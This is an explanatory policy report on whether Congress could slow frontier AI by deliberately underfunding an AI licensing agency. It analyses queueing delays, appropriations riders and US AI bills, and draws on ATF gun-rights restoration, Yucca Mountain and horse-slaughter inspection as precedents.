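# Deliberately underfunding an AI licensing agency to slow frontier AI

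## What the strategy is and how a licensing agency gets its money

A licensing regime forbids an activity until a public body approves it. New drugs and nuclear power stations need such approval in the United States. Proposals to license artificial intelligence usually cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. A developer might need a licence to train a model, to release it, or both. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The federal government later became less supportive of AI regulation.

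An agency that issues AI licences needs staff to read applications and test models. If it has too few, licences are delayed, and so are the models that need them. Under a strategy of deliberate underfunding, people who want AI to advance more slowly would help pass a licensing law, then try to keep the agency too short of money to issue licences as fast as developers want. This would slow frontier AI without any member of Congress having to vote for a pause.

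### No money, or too little

The strategy has two versions. In the unfunded version, the agency gets no money to review applications, so it can't approve any. The licensing law then works as a ban for as long as the agency lacks that money. It holds back careful and reckless developers alike, and anyone who reads the budget can see that the reviews are unfunded.

In the thin-funding version, the agency can review some applications, but no faster than they arrive. If developers file 12 applications a year and the staff can finish 8, the backlog grows by four a year. A developer that applies at the end of the first year waits about six months for its turn, one that applies at the end of the second year waits about twelve, and the wait keeps growing until somebody adds staff or developers stop applying.

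Now suppose the staff can finish 13 applications a year, one more than arrives. Because applications come in bunches and some reviews run long, an agency with so little spare capacity rarely clears its backlog. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one review team, random arrivals and random review times, the average time from filing to decision is 1/(μ − λ) years, where μ is the number of reviews the team can finish in a year and λ is the number of applications. With 13 reviews and 12 applications, the average time to a decision is one year, although an average review takes only four weeks of work. If the team could finish 24 reviews a year, it would be one month.

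The formula also shows that thin funding would be a poor way to control speed. Near the limit, small changes in staffing produce very large changes in delay. If an agency loses two examiners or gets a few months of heavy applications, a tolerable wait can become an endless one, and nobody can control delay that precisely with a yearly budget. Thin funding also requires somebody to decide whose application the staff will read next, a choice the unfunded version avoids. However, thin funding is far easier to deny as a strategy, because many public offices have backlogs and few people assume they are deliberate.

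### What happens while the agency is silent

Neither version slows anything unless the law makes the applicant wait. The default rule determines whether an applicant must wait or may go ahead until the agency decides.

Most arguments about underfunded regulators concern agencies that enforce rules. A factory can run until an inspector finds something wrong with it, so cutting the number of inspectors leaves the factory less constrained. But if the factory needs a permit before it can open, cutting the staff who review permits delays its opening.

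Short staffing at the Environmental Protection Agency used to let new chemicals into production and now delays them, because Congress changed what happens when the agency does not act in time. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the agency before it makes a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could generally start production if the review period, normally 90 days, ended and the agency had not acted. Congress then amended the law so that the agency must reach a finding on the chemical's risk before production can begin.

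Plans for AI divide along the same line, and most are permissive. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would require developers to submit models before release to CAISI, the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models (renamed CAISSI in the autumn). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the centre could not block a release, and that the developer could ship anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement is therefore only as effective as the centre's capacity allows. Cutting such an agency's budget would remove the check without slowing releases.

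An agency that only has the power to block models also leaves untested ones free to be released. Anthropic, another leading developer, proposed a testing regime in the same month under which, in Khan's summary, the government could stop or reverse deployments that fail. Senate negotiators were working on something similar in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. An agency without testers would struggle to judge whether a model is unsafe and to defend that judgement in court.

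In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the bill closest to a default of "no". It would keep an advanced AI system out of interstate or foreign commerce until the system met safety criteria under a testing programme at the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). If the department had no testers, and the law offered no other way to show that a model met the criteria, no new advanced model could enter that commerce. The sponsors gave no sign of wanting that. The bill's purposes clause, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is about supplying Congress with test data for later regulation, which a programme without testers could not produce.

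### Agencies that somebody meant to weaken

Political scientists and lawyers have studied deliberately weakened agencies for decades, nearly always with enforcement in mind. Terry Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), argued that the losers of a fight in Congress often help design the agency they opposed, and use that influence to make it clumsy. One example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, created in 1972, which had to invite outside groups to draft safety standards even though it could have written them faster itself. Moe added that an agency's supporters weaken it too. They expect to lose power one day, so they bind the agency with detailed rules that their successors cannot easily get around. Those supporters accept the clumsiness in exchange for protection, whereas advocates who underfunded an AI licensing agency would want the clumsiness itself.

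Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs named the wider practice in *Structural Deregulation* (2021). A president who wants less regulation can repeal rules, which requires public notice and has to hold up in court. The president can also weaken an agency's staff, leadership, budget, expertise and reputation while leaving every rule on the books. Freeman and Jacobs worry that courts are badly placed to respond to this, because judges review particular decisions and the damage builds up across many small ones. Their concern also applies to a licensing agency, but the term "deregulation" doesn't fit there because it implies that weakening the agency frees the industry.

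David Noll's *Administrative Sabotage* (2022) defines sabotage by its motive. Agencies often shirk their duties or drift from what Congress wanted, but Noll uses "sabotage" only when an agency sets out to kill or nullify a programme it is supposed to run, typically because a president cannot get Congress to repeal it. The term would plainly apply if an AI agency's own leaders slowed its work in order to defeat the statute. It fits badly if Congress passed a licensing law and then declined to fund it, since Congress is free to refuse money for programmes it has created. The strategy is therefore on firmer legal ground when appropriators carry it out than when officials do.

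### Four levers on an agency's money

A federal agency normally needs two laws before it can work. The first creates the agency and sets its duties. The committees that oversee the subject write this law, and it generally stays in force until Congress changes it. The second is the yearly appropriation, which gives the agency money to spend. The House and Senate appropriations committees write it. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated.

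The law that creates an agency often names a sum for it without providing the money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if that bill passed, the centre would only have permission to receive money, and appropriators would still have to provide it.

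A licensing agency can go unfunded by accident. When Congress misses its budget deadline, as it does in most years, it passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending and usually forbids new activities. A new agency has no previous spending to continue, so if the ban on unlicensed models took effect on a fixed date, it could begin before the agency had money to issue licenses.

A budget rider is a clause in an appropriation that forbids spending money on a named task. An agency with a small budget can still move staff from other work to reviewing licences, but a rider can forbid that work however much money the agency has. The rider normally expires with the appropriation, so Congress must renew it each year. Staff often copy such clauses from one year's bill into the next, and anyone who wants one removed has to challenge it.

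The greatest threat to the strategy is the user fee, a charge paid by applicants that funds the agency's review. Congress controls fees too. They go into the general Treasury unless a law lets the agency keep them, and Congress often caps how much of them the agency can spend through its appropriation. But frontier developers could easily pay fees and would have good reason to offer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, puts a developer in its top tier only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. An agency budget of $100 million a year, the figure in an earlier draft of the bill, would be about 3 percent of the average yearly spending of a developer at that threshold. Advocates who wanted to keep the agency underfunded would have to keep fees out of the law while applicants asked to be charged.

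The president sends Congress a budget request, can veto the resulting spending bill, and releases the money to agencies in instalments through the White House budget office. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to refuse to spend what Congress has provided, but a president can still weaken a fully funded agency by freezing hiring or leaving the director's post vacant. Advocates of slower AI have none of these powers, so they would need an ally who does and who would keep helping after the companies began to complain.

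### A possibility that nobody seems to have proposed

No advocate of slower AI appears to have publicly proposed that Congress deliberately underfund an AI licensing agency. Safety groups have instead publicly asked for policies that require competent staff. In September 2026, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders through Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calling for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* complains that the bill would set up an "unprepared, underpowered office".

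The published proposals most similar to this strategy call for requirements that developers cannot yet meet, such as explaining how a model works internally before releasing it. Those requirements would also slow AI without being called a "pause", but developers could end the delay by solving the safety problem. The queue at an underfunded agency would end once the agency got more money, whether or not models had become safer.

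### US law in December 2026

No federal statute creates a licensing agency for frontier models. Developers are subject to state laws such as California's SB 53, and under a June 2026 executive order they are asked to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports. In September Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz introduced a bill to require safety and security tests before release. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner was doubtful from the start ("Probably won't happen"). Senator Ted Cruz then blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports. The bill would give an AI Safety Board access to models 45 days before release. After that, a developer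 that had heard nothing could release its model, unless the law also required the board's consent. The board would depend on yearly appropriations unless Congress funded it through fees. Warner's separate July bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is similar. Developers would have to give a model to an existing centre at the National Security Agency 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The agency's guidance after testing would be voluntary, so a developer that had handed its model over on time could release it without hearing back. Other federal agencies would pay the cost of using the test facility, while private researchers would get a subsidy.

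The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would license auditors but not models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would publish a report before or when they deploy a model and would not need approval. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, so here too government inaction favours release. Underfunding the new office could still leave the largest developers with a duty they could not perform, because they would have to retain a licensed auditor, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and an office without staff might license none. Even then, they would face no ban on release. The LessWrong post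 on the bill's implementing office finds no authorized appropriation and very little power to charge fees, whereas the earlier draft had authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The newest plan is the outline of a SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November. The announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but mentions neither an approval step nor a source of funds. On that description, a developer that heard nothing from the government could release its model.

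## Gun-rights restoration in the United States: a licensing duty left unfunded

US federal law bars several groups of people from possessing guns, including anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Section 925(c) of title 18 of the US Code lets them ask the government to lift the ban. Since 1992 Congress has left that section in place but has forbidden the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which handled the applications, to spend money on them. This is the closest precedent for the unfunded version of the strategy, because the ban stays in force until an official lifts it, and for more than thirty years ATF could not give an individual applicant any answer.

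### How people got their gun rights back

Congress created the procedure in 1965 so that Winchester, the gun maker, could stay in business despite its parent company's felony conviction, according to the Department of Justice's April 2002 brief in *United States v. Bean*. In 1986 Congress opened the procedure to people convicted of gun crimes and gave rejected applicants the right to challenge the decision in federal district court.

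An applicant must show that they are unlikely to endanger the public and that relief would not be contrary to the public interest. Even then, the government may refuse. The statute gave the decision to the Secretary of the Treasury, who delegated it to ATF, then a Treasury bureau. ATF agents interviewed the applicant, then employers, neighbours, friends and the probation officer.

*Putting Guns Back Into Criminals’ Hands*, a 1992 study by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, counts 7,261 applicants between 1985 and 1990, of whom 2,307 got their rights back. Roughly another third dropped out, and ATF turned down the rest. Estimates for the whole decade conflict. Senator Frank Lautenberg, who opposed the programme, put applications from 1981 to 1991 at well over 13,000 in the Congressional Record (1995), while an abstract from the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs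 gives more than 22,000. Lautenberg's figure fits the yearly average in the 1992 study much better.

The programme was small, with between 35 and 46 full-time employees a year and a cost that rose from about $2.8 million in 1985 to $4.3 million in 1991, according to ATF figures in the Violence Policy Center study. Lautenberg preferred to cite the cost per waiver granted, which was about $10,000 in the late 1980s. The cost per applicant, successful or not, was about $2,400 from 1985 to 1990, which a fee could have covered.

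### From a failed repeal to a yearly rider

The people who stopped the programme first tried to repeal it. The Violence Policy Center had collected the case files of 100 successful applicants and publicised the crimes that some people committed after getting their guns back. ATF estimated that only 2.6 percent of those who received relief between 1985 and 1989 reoffended, but their crimes included attempted murder and child molestation, and Congress heard a good deal about these crimes.

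Lautenberg and Senator Paul Simon sponsored a repeal bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Stop Arming Felons Act* (1992) records the hearing that Simon chaired on it that May. The bill would have abolished the federal procedure. According to the Office of Justice Programs, it would also have stopped states from restoring violent felons' gun rights along with their other civil rights. Representatives of police organisations spoke in favour. Congress did not pass the bill, and the Justice Department later said it was impossible to know why.

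Congress then reached much the same result through the budget. A rider in ATF's 1992 appropriation forbade the bureau to use the money "to investigate or act upon" applications under section 925(c). The Senate Appropriations Committee said that the work took about 40 staff-years annually, which ATF could better use to fight violent crime, and that a wrong decision could have devastating consequences for innocent people.

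Supporters of the rider were open about its purpose. By 1995 the House committee was writing that people who commit felonies should not get their gun rights back at all. A year later, Simon told the Senate that the goal "has always been to prohibit convicted felons from getting their guns back". The Department of Justice quoted his speech to the Supreme Court. The Violence Policy Center's *Trump Administration Reviving Federal Guns-for-Felons Program* links the defunding to the center's own research, and the NRA (2025), the main gun-rights lobby, complains that members of Congress relied on the center's advocacy.

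Congress has renewed the rider year after year, most recently in January 2026, under presidents and majorities of both parties. The one important change came in the second year, when Congress allowed ATF to spend money on applications from corporations, an exception it has kept since.

The exception is a bad sign for anyone hoping to copy the rider for AI, because frontier AI developers are very rich corporations. Corporations waited about a year for relief from the rider, while people with felony convictions, who have little money and few allies in Congress, waited more than three decades.

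The rider also left other legal routes open. Federal law disregards a state conviction if the state has expunged it or set it aside, and often if the state has restored the person's civil rights. Many people with state convictions could therefore recover their gun rights without ATF, while those with federal convictions generally needed a presidential pardon. The failed bill would have narrowed the state route, which the rider could not do because it only restricted ATF's spending.

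### Why Thomas Bean could not appeal

In March 1998, Thomas Lamar Bean, a gun dealer, went to a gun show in Laredo, Texas, and then drove into Mexico for dinner. Mexican officials found about 200 rounds of ammunition in his car. Bean said he had told his associates to remove all of it and they had missed a box. A Mexican court sentenced him to five years for importing ammunition, of which he spent about five months in custody. He lost his gun rights in the United States because of the conviction, and when he applied to ATF for relief, the bureau returned his application unprocessed, citing the rider.

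Bean sued. Section 925(c) lets an applicant go to court if the Secretary has "denied" the application, and Bean argued that refusing to process it amounted to a denial. A district judge in Texas held a hearing, found that Bean was not dangerous and restored his rights. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed. It reasoned that Congress had not clearly suspended the right to relief just by barring ATF from spending money on applications. Five other appeals courts had already ruled the opposite way, and a sixth did so before the Supreme Court heard the case.

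In *United States et al. v. Bean* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Bean. Justice Clarence Thomas read "denied" to mean that ATF had decided the applicant failed the statutory test. ATF had made no decision about Bean, so a judge had nothing to review. Thomas found support in the rest of the section, which has ATF first make the policy judgments of whether a person is dangerous and whether relief serves the public. A judge may take new evidence only in exceptional cases, which suggests that Congress expected judges to check ATF's work rather than do it themselves. The Fifth Circuit (2003) then sent the case back for dismissal.

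The rider stopped ATF from refusing applications as well as from granting them, so applicants could not use the right of appeal in section 925(c), which requires a refusal. But the ruling depends heavily on how Congress wrote that section. An AI licensing law could treat six months without a decision as a refusal, or let a developer sue over delay. Developers' lawyers would ask for such a clause, and a rider on the agency's budget would not by itself remove it.

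Bean might also have sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, which requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In its *United States v. Bean* reply brief, the Department of Justice accepted that he could have done so, but said he would have lost because ATF was obeying Congress. The Sixth Circuit had made the same point two years earlier in *James Michael Mullis v. United States of America* (2000), reasoning that an applicant could hardly call ATF's inaction unlawful or unreasonable when Congress had told the bureau not to spend the money.

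This argument rests on a rule that Congress can suspend a law through an appropriation if it does so clearly. The rider's text largely met that standard by itself, but the government's lawyers also cited the committee reports and Simon's speech as proof of what Congress wanted, so the sponsors' openness helped them in court. Advocates who disguised a deliberately inadequate budget for an AI agency as ordinary thrift would give their side less to cite.

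The government's lawyers also ruled out user fees, because ATF could not spend them on applications without an appropriation. Congress had therefore blocked both ways of funding the work as long as ATF was responsible for it.

### Yucca Mountain, where the regulator still had money

Congress stopped funding the review of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, without ever passing a comparable rider against licensing it. The regulator shut the review down before spending the money it already had.

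The Nuclear Waste Policy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve or reject the repository within three years of an application, or four if it explains the delay. The Department of Energy applied in June 2008. After the Obama administration turned against the project, the department tried to withdraw the application in March 2010, but the commission's licensing board refused to allow it. The commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, ordered the staff to end their review that October. The board suspended the hearings in September 2011, and Congress has provided no money for the review in any fiscal year since.

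South Carolina and Washington, two states that store nuclear waste because there is no permanent site, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels an agency to carry out a legal duty. In August 2012 the court put the case on hold to give Congress time to pass a law ending the licensing process. Congress did nothing, and a year later the court voted two to one to order the commission to resume the process.

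Judge Kavanaugh (2013), writing for the majority in *In re Aiken County*, held that the commission had at least $11.1 million left and had to use it. The commission had objected that this was too little to finish the job, that Congress would probably not provide more, and that recent budgets showed Congress wanted the work to stop. Kavanaugh answered that an agency must go as far as its money allows and may not guess at future appropriations, and that a small or empty budget does not repeal a statutory duty. He added that disliking the policy did not entitle the commission to stop. However, he accepted that an agency "obviously cannot move forward" with a programme if Congress appropriates nothing for it.

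Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the order would achieve nothing. The staff had already dismantled the computer system for the case and stored the documents, and he predicted that they would spend part of the money unpacking their boxes and the rest packing them up again. The commission had asked for $99.1 million in the last year it expected the review to go ahead. The parties still had 288 disputed claims to argue, with more than 100 expert witnesses for the first phase.

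He was wrong about the review but right about the licence. The commission had $13.5 million on the day of the ruling, according to a letter to Congress by its head of congressional affairs, Dacus (2025). It spent $8.4 million of that completing its safety report, which came out in January 2015. The staff concluded that the site met the requirements except that the Department of Energy lacked certain land and water rights, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain* explains. They also finished a supplement to the environmental study. But the hearings were still suspended in October 2024, and the commission cannot issue a licence without them.

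The Trump administration asked for money to restart the process in its budgets for 2018 and 2019. Congress did not enact the first request. For 2019, the House voted for $100 million more than the administration requested, and the Senate voted to provide nothing (Congressional Research Service, 2018). By June 2025 the commission had $208,718 left from the old appropriations, and it spent $376 of that during the month. It was still sending Congress status reports on the remainder the following spring (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). Although opponents of the repository lost the lawsuit, they got most of what they wanted, because the court could make the commission spend its existing money but could not make Congress provide more.

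### How long courts wait for a slow agency

*Bean* and *Aiken County* are fairly consistent. Courts will leave an application unanswered for decades if Congress has openly forbidden the agency to spend money on it. They will also excuse an agency that has run out of money, including whatever remained from earlier budgets. They are much less forgiving of officials who have the money and a duty to act but stop because they oppose the result.

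Thin funding falls between these cases, since the agency is working but has too few people. Here judges usually apply six considerations from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 decision by the same Washington appeals court, which lawyers call the TRAC factors:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable in the statute can show what is reasonable.
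- Delays that might be acceptable in economic regulation are less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake.
- The court should consider what more important or competing work the agency would have to put aside.
- It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- It can find a delay unreasonable without finding any improper motive.

The fourth consideration gives an understaffed agency its best defence. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, a 1991 case about generic drugs, the court found that the regulator had missed its legal deadline but declined to order a decision, because moving one company to the front of the queue would push the others back and the judges had no power to hire more reviewers. A court would likewise refuse to order a decision for an AI developer stuck in a backlog, unless the developer could show that the agency was treating it unfairly.

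The precedents that Garland listed in his dissent from Kavanaugh's opinion show that the court can tolerate long delays. It declined to intervene when a mine-safety agency was eight years past a statutory deadline, and again when the aviation regulator had taken ten years to issue a rule. In two other cases it refused to act after three years and stepped in after six. Several of these disputes concerned general rules, and a company waiting for its own licence could show a more direct loss. Even so, three years would be a very long wait for a developer that releases new models every few months. The developer could lose most of a model's value to an underfunded agency's delay before a judge intervened.

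That patience has limits, and in the mine-safety case the court warned that an agency cannot blame its small staff and budget forever. It had also said in *Barr* that an agency that shows bad faith, or complete indifference to a deadline, will have trouble defending its priorities. In the Yucca Mountain case, the concurring judge, Raymond Randolph, described Jaczko's conduct as a "systematic campaign of noncompliance" and cited an inspector general's finding that Jaczko had told staff to remove key findings from their reports. An AI agency with a real backlog could lose its best defence if emails showed that its director had planned the delay.

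### The way around the rider

ATF moved from the Treasury to the Justice Department in 2003, and the power to grant relief now belongs to the Attorney General. In March 2025 the Attorney General took back the authority delegated to ATF. The department proposed a new procedure that July and completed the rule in August 2026. The department's Office of the Pardon Attorney is the contact for the programme and has been developing its application website.

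The Department of Justice's *Application for Relief from Disabilities Imposed by Federal Laws* (2026) argues that the rider does not block the new procedure. The rider appears in ATF's funding paragraph and covers only "the funds appropriated herein", while nearby riders cover the whole department's money. The department also says that Congress wanted to save ATF agents' time, which the new procedure does not use. A separate rider has barred ATF since 1994 from transferring its functions to other agencies, but the department argues that this function always belonged to the Attorney General and was only delegated to ATF.

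In 2002 the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court nearly the opposite. Bean had argued late in his case that the Secretary of the Treasury could still grant relief personally. The department replied that the Secretary had delegated the power, and that even if he took it back, paying for the work from general funds would be an "impermissible circumvention" of the rider. The Court said in a footnote that Bean had raised the argument too late and that it faced several difficulties, the first being the delegation. The Attorney General has now removed that difficulty. The objection about general funds remains, and a firearm-safety group raised a similar one during the public comment period.

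The department's reading of the text is plausible, since Congress knows how to write a broader rider. Its account of the rider's purpose is weaker. Saving agents' time was a main theme of the 1992 committee reports, but that goal does not explain why the House committee wrote in 1995 that felons should not recover their gun rights, or why Simon objected to moving the work to the courts. Associated Press reporter Richer (2026), in *Justice Department creates a new pathway to restore gun rights*, describes the rule as an attempt to get around the restriction.

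Congress could close the gap by forbidding the use of any federal money to process individual applications, but the president, whose own Justice Department opened the gap, could veto that change. An AI rider could have the same weakness. If a licensing law gave the power to the Commerce Secretary and a rider stopped only the department's AI testing centre from spending money on reviews, the Secretary could give the work to another office. Advocates would need to bar every federal office from spending money on reviews, and to do so before an administration that wanted faster approvals moved the work.

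Under the new programme, the Department of Justice will ordinarily refuse relief to people convicted of violent crimes, registered sex offenders and several other groups. The department's *Federal Firearm Rights Restoration* page set out a schedule under which invited candidates could apply from 25 September 2026 and the first 5,000 members of the public from 4 November. Those 5,000 places are about four times the number of people who applied in an average year in the late 1980s. Another 500 people could apply from 4 January 2027, when the department planned to start charging a fee.

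## Horse slaughter inspection: a defunded approval and a trade that moved abroad

Congress used a similar rider to stop the slaughter of horses for meat in the United States. Since the 2006 budget year, except for about two years, it has barred the Department of Agriculture from paying the inspectors a slaughterhouse needs to sell horse meat for people to eat. Unlike the gun applicants, the slaughterhouses had an agency willing to let them pay for the inspections themselves, and horse dealers could send their animals to Canada or Mexico.

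### Why a missing inspector closes a slaughterhouse

The Federal Meat Inspection Act requires government inspectors to examine cattle, sheep, pigs, goats and horses before they enter a slaughterhouse that sells meat for human food, and to examine the carcasses afterwards. Slaughtering these animals for human food is therefore forbidden by default, so a plant without inspectors has to stop. The act does not cover slaughter for pet food or glue.

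By 2005 three plants were slaughtering horses for human food: Beltex and Dallas Crown in Texas, and Cavel International in DeKalb, Illinois. All three had foreign owners and sold mainly to Europe and Asia. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Horse Welfare* (2011) that the plants slaughtered almost 105,000 horses in 2006 and exported meat worth about $65 million.

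As with gun rights, opponents of horse slaughter first tried to change the underlying law. Between 2001 and 2004, members of Congress introduced bills to ban horse slaughter and the export of horses for slaughter, but none passed. In November 2005, opponents instead won an amendment to the annual agriculture spending law. From 10 March 2006, the department could not use that law's money to pay anyone to inspect horses before slaughter or on the way there. Critics of the amendment warned in the House debate that it would only push the slaughter across the borders.

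### The plants offer to pay

Thirteen days after the rider became law, the three plants asked the department to let them pay for the inspections. The department agreed in February 2006, a month before the money stopped. The Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Ante-Mortem Inspection of Horses* (2006) set a rate of $43.64 an hour and estimated that each plant would need 10 to 15 hours a week. The three plants together would pay about $68,000 to $102,000 a year, less than 0.2 percent of what they earned from exports. Like drug companies that help fund the review of their own products, the plants would lose far more if they had no inspector than they would pay in fees.

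The department based its justification on Congress's own explanation of the rider. The House and Senate negotiators had written that the department was still "obliged under existing statutes" to inspect meat for human consumption, and that the rider limited only the use of appropriated money. The department used this statement to get around the rider, whereas the government in the gun case had used the sponsors' statements to help defend that case's rider in court. The plants slaughtered about 11,000 more horses in 2006 than in 2005.

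The Humane Society of the United States and other opponents sued. In March 2007 a federal judge in Washington, D.C. struck down the fee programme because the department had not considered its environmental effects. The department argued that an environmental review could not have changed its decision, because it had a legal duty to provide inspections. Kollar-Kotelly (2007), in *Humane Soc. of US v. Johanns*, answered that the Meat Inspection Act makes the United States bear the cost of inspection, so it could not have required the department to charge the plants. The department had relied on a different law to do so. The fee programme was therefore the department's choice, and because the plants could not operate without it, the department should have considered the plants' environmental effects.

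The ruling was a fragile victory for the rider's supporters, since the department could have done the review and reissued the rule. The Horse's *Horse Slaughter to Resume In Illinois* reported that an appeals court also suspended the ruling on 1 May by two votes to one, which let the Illinois plant reopen. The appeal ended without a decision on whether the fees were lawful. The plant had closed for other reasons by the time the D.C. Circuit disposed of the appeal in *Humane Society of the United States v. Cavel International, Inc* (2008).

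Congress blocked the fees in its spending law for 2008. *Horse Slaughter Prevention Bills and Issues* (Becker 2008) describes the new wording as a ban on using appropriated funds or user fees to inspect horses for human food. An AI rider would need to ban the use of both funding sources from the start.

### State laws closed the last plants

The rider did not close the Texas plants. In January 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that a 1949 Texas law against selling or possessing horse meat applied to them. GAO dates their closure to May, but the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Horse inspections for a fee not allowed, court says* (2007) reports that they had stopped processing horse meat for export after the January decision, when the inspection fees were still legal.

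The rider had a brief effect in Illinois. Cavel closed when the judge struck down the fee programme in late March and could reopen after the appeals court intervened on 1 May. Later that month the governor signed a state ban on slaughtering horses for human food. The plant then closed and reopened as its challenge to the ban moved through the courts. AP's *Last U.S. horse slaughter plant to reopen* (2007) reported two closures under the state law in two months. Cavel closed permanently on 21 September after another appeals court upheld the ban, according to Equus' *Illinois Slaughter Plant Closes* (2007).

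State law ended American horse slaughter in 2007, though campaigners tend to credit the rider. *2026 Should Be the Year Congress Ends the Export of American Horses*, from the animal-welfare group ASPCA, attributes the end of slaughter to the loss of inspection money. The rider has since kept companies from opening plants in other states, and it would probably have closed the three old plants in 2008 even without the state laws, once Congress had blocked the fees.

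The rider also blocked inspection by state governments. A 2008 law allowed some small plants with state inspectors to sell meat across state lines. The department excluded horse meat because the law required it to repay states at least 60 percent of their inspection costs, and the rider forbade that repayment.

### Where the horses went

The Senate Appropriations Committee asked GAO to examine what had happened to horses since the plants closed. American trade records do not show why a horse is exported, so GAO estimated exports for slaughter from Canadian and Mexican import statistics and listed these estimates alongside the Department of Agriculture's count of domestic slaughter. The last column adds the two.

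| Year | Slaughtered in the US | Exported for slaughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 66,183 | 23,782 | 89,965 |
| 2005 | 94,037 | 25,145 | 119,182 |
| 2006 | 104,899 | 32,789 | 137,688 |
| 2007 | 29,767 | 78,061 | 107,828 |
| 2008 | 0 | 99,049 | 99,049 |
| 2009 | 0 | 109,487 | 109,487 |
| 2010 | 0 | 137,984 | 137,984 |

Between 2006 and 2010, exports of American horses for slaughter in Canada rose by 148 percent, and exports for slaughter in Mexico rose by 660 percent. By 2010, almost exactly as many American horses were going to slaughter as in the last full year that the domestic plants operated.

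The total fell at first, and in 2008 it was 28 percent below the 2006 level. The true drop may have been smaller. Exports of horses for other purposes, such as breeding and showing, rose from about 21,000 in 2007 to 55,000 in 2008, and department officials thought that some of these animals were going to foreign feedlots to gain weight before slaughter. At best, closing the American plants reduced horse slaughter for about three years.

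These figures reflect the end of domestic slaughter and do not separate its causes. Texas and Illinois did more than Congress to cause the 2007 surge. The rider matters more from 2008 on, because without it a company could have replaced the closed plants by building in a state that allowed them.

### Cheaper horses and longer journeys

GAO also studied 12,003 sales at horse auctions in Montana, Oklahoma and Virginia between spring 2004 and spring 2010. It compared prices before and after the start of 2007, controlling for each horse's age, sex and breed, the place and season of the sale, and regional unemployment. GAO estimated that the end of domestic slaughter lowered prices by about 21 percent near the bottom of the market and 8 percent at the median, with no clear effect on more expensive horses. This is consistent with slaughter buyers bidding mostly for the cheapest animals.

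The study's summary attributes a further fall of 4 to 5 percent to the recession. This probably understates the recession's effect, because the technical appendix gives roughly the same figure for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, and American unemployment about doubled between 2007 and 2010. The 21 percent is a rough estimate, because the model may not separate the effect of the closures from that of other changes after 2007.

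The evidence that journeys grew longer is stronger. GAO sampled 396 shipping certificates and found that the average recorded trip to slaughter rose from 550 miles in 2005 and 2006 to 753 miles in 2008 and 2009. The true distances were probably longer, because dealers often labelled a horse "for slaughter" only on the last leg of its journey. Once a horse crossed the border, American rules on humane transport and slaughter no longer applied.

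The rider also covered inspections in transit, which made it harder to protect horses before they reached the border. In 2010 a federal officer checking a truck found that a mare had given birth on the way, which suggested that the shipper had broken a rule against transporting mares about to foal. The officer could not examine the horses to identify the mother because the rider barred spending money on inspecting them.

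It is less clear whether the closures led owners to neglect more horses, and no national data exist to settle the question. State veterinarians in all 17 states that GAO surveyed said horse welfare had declined, and most often blamed the end of domestic slaughter and the recession. In Colorado, investigations of abuse and neglect rose to 1,588 in 2009 from either 975 or 1,067 in 2005 (the study gives both figures), an increase of 63 or 49 percent. The Humane Society blamed the recession and pointed out that California had seen no documented rise in neglect after it restricted the trade in 1998.

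GAO suggested that Congress either consider paying for inspections again or ban both domestic slaughter and exports for slaughter outright.

### Two years without the rider

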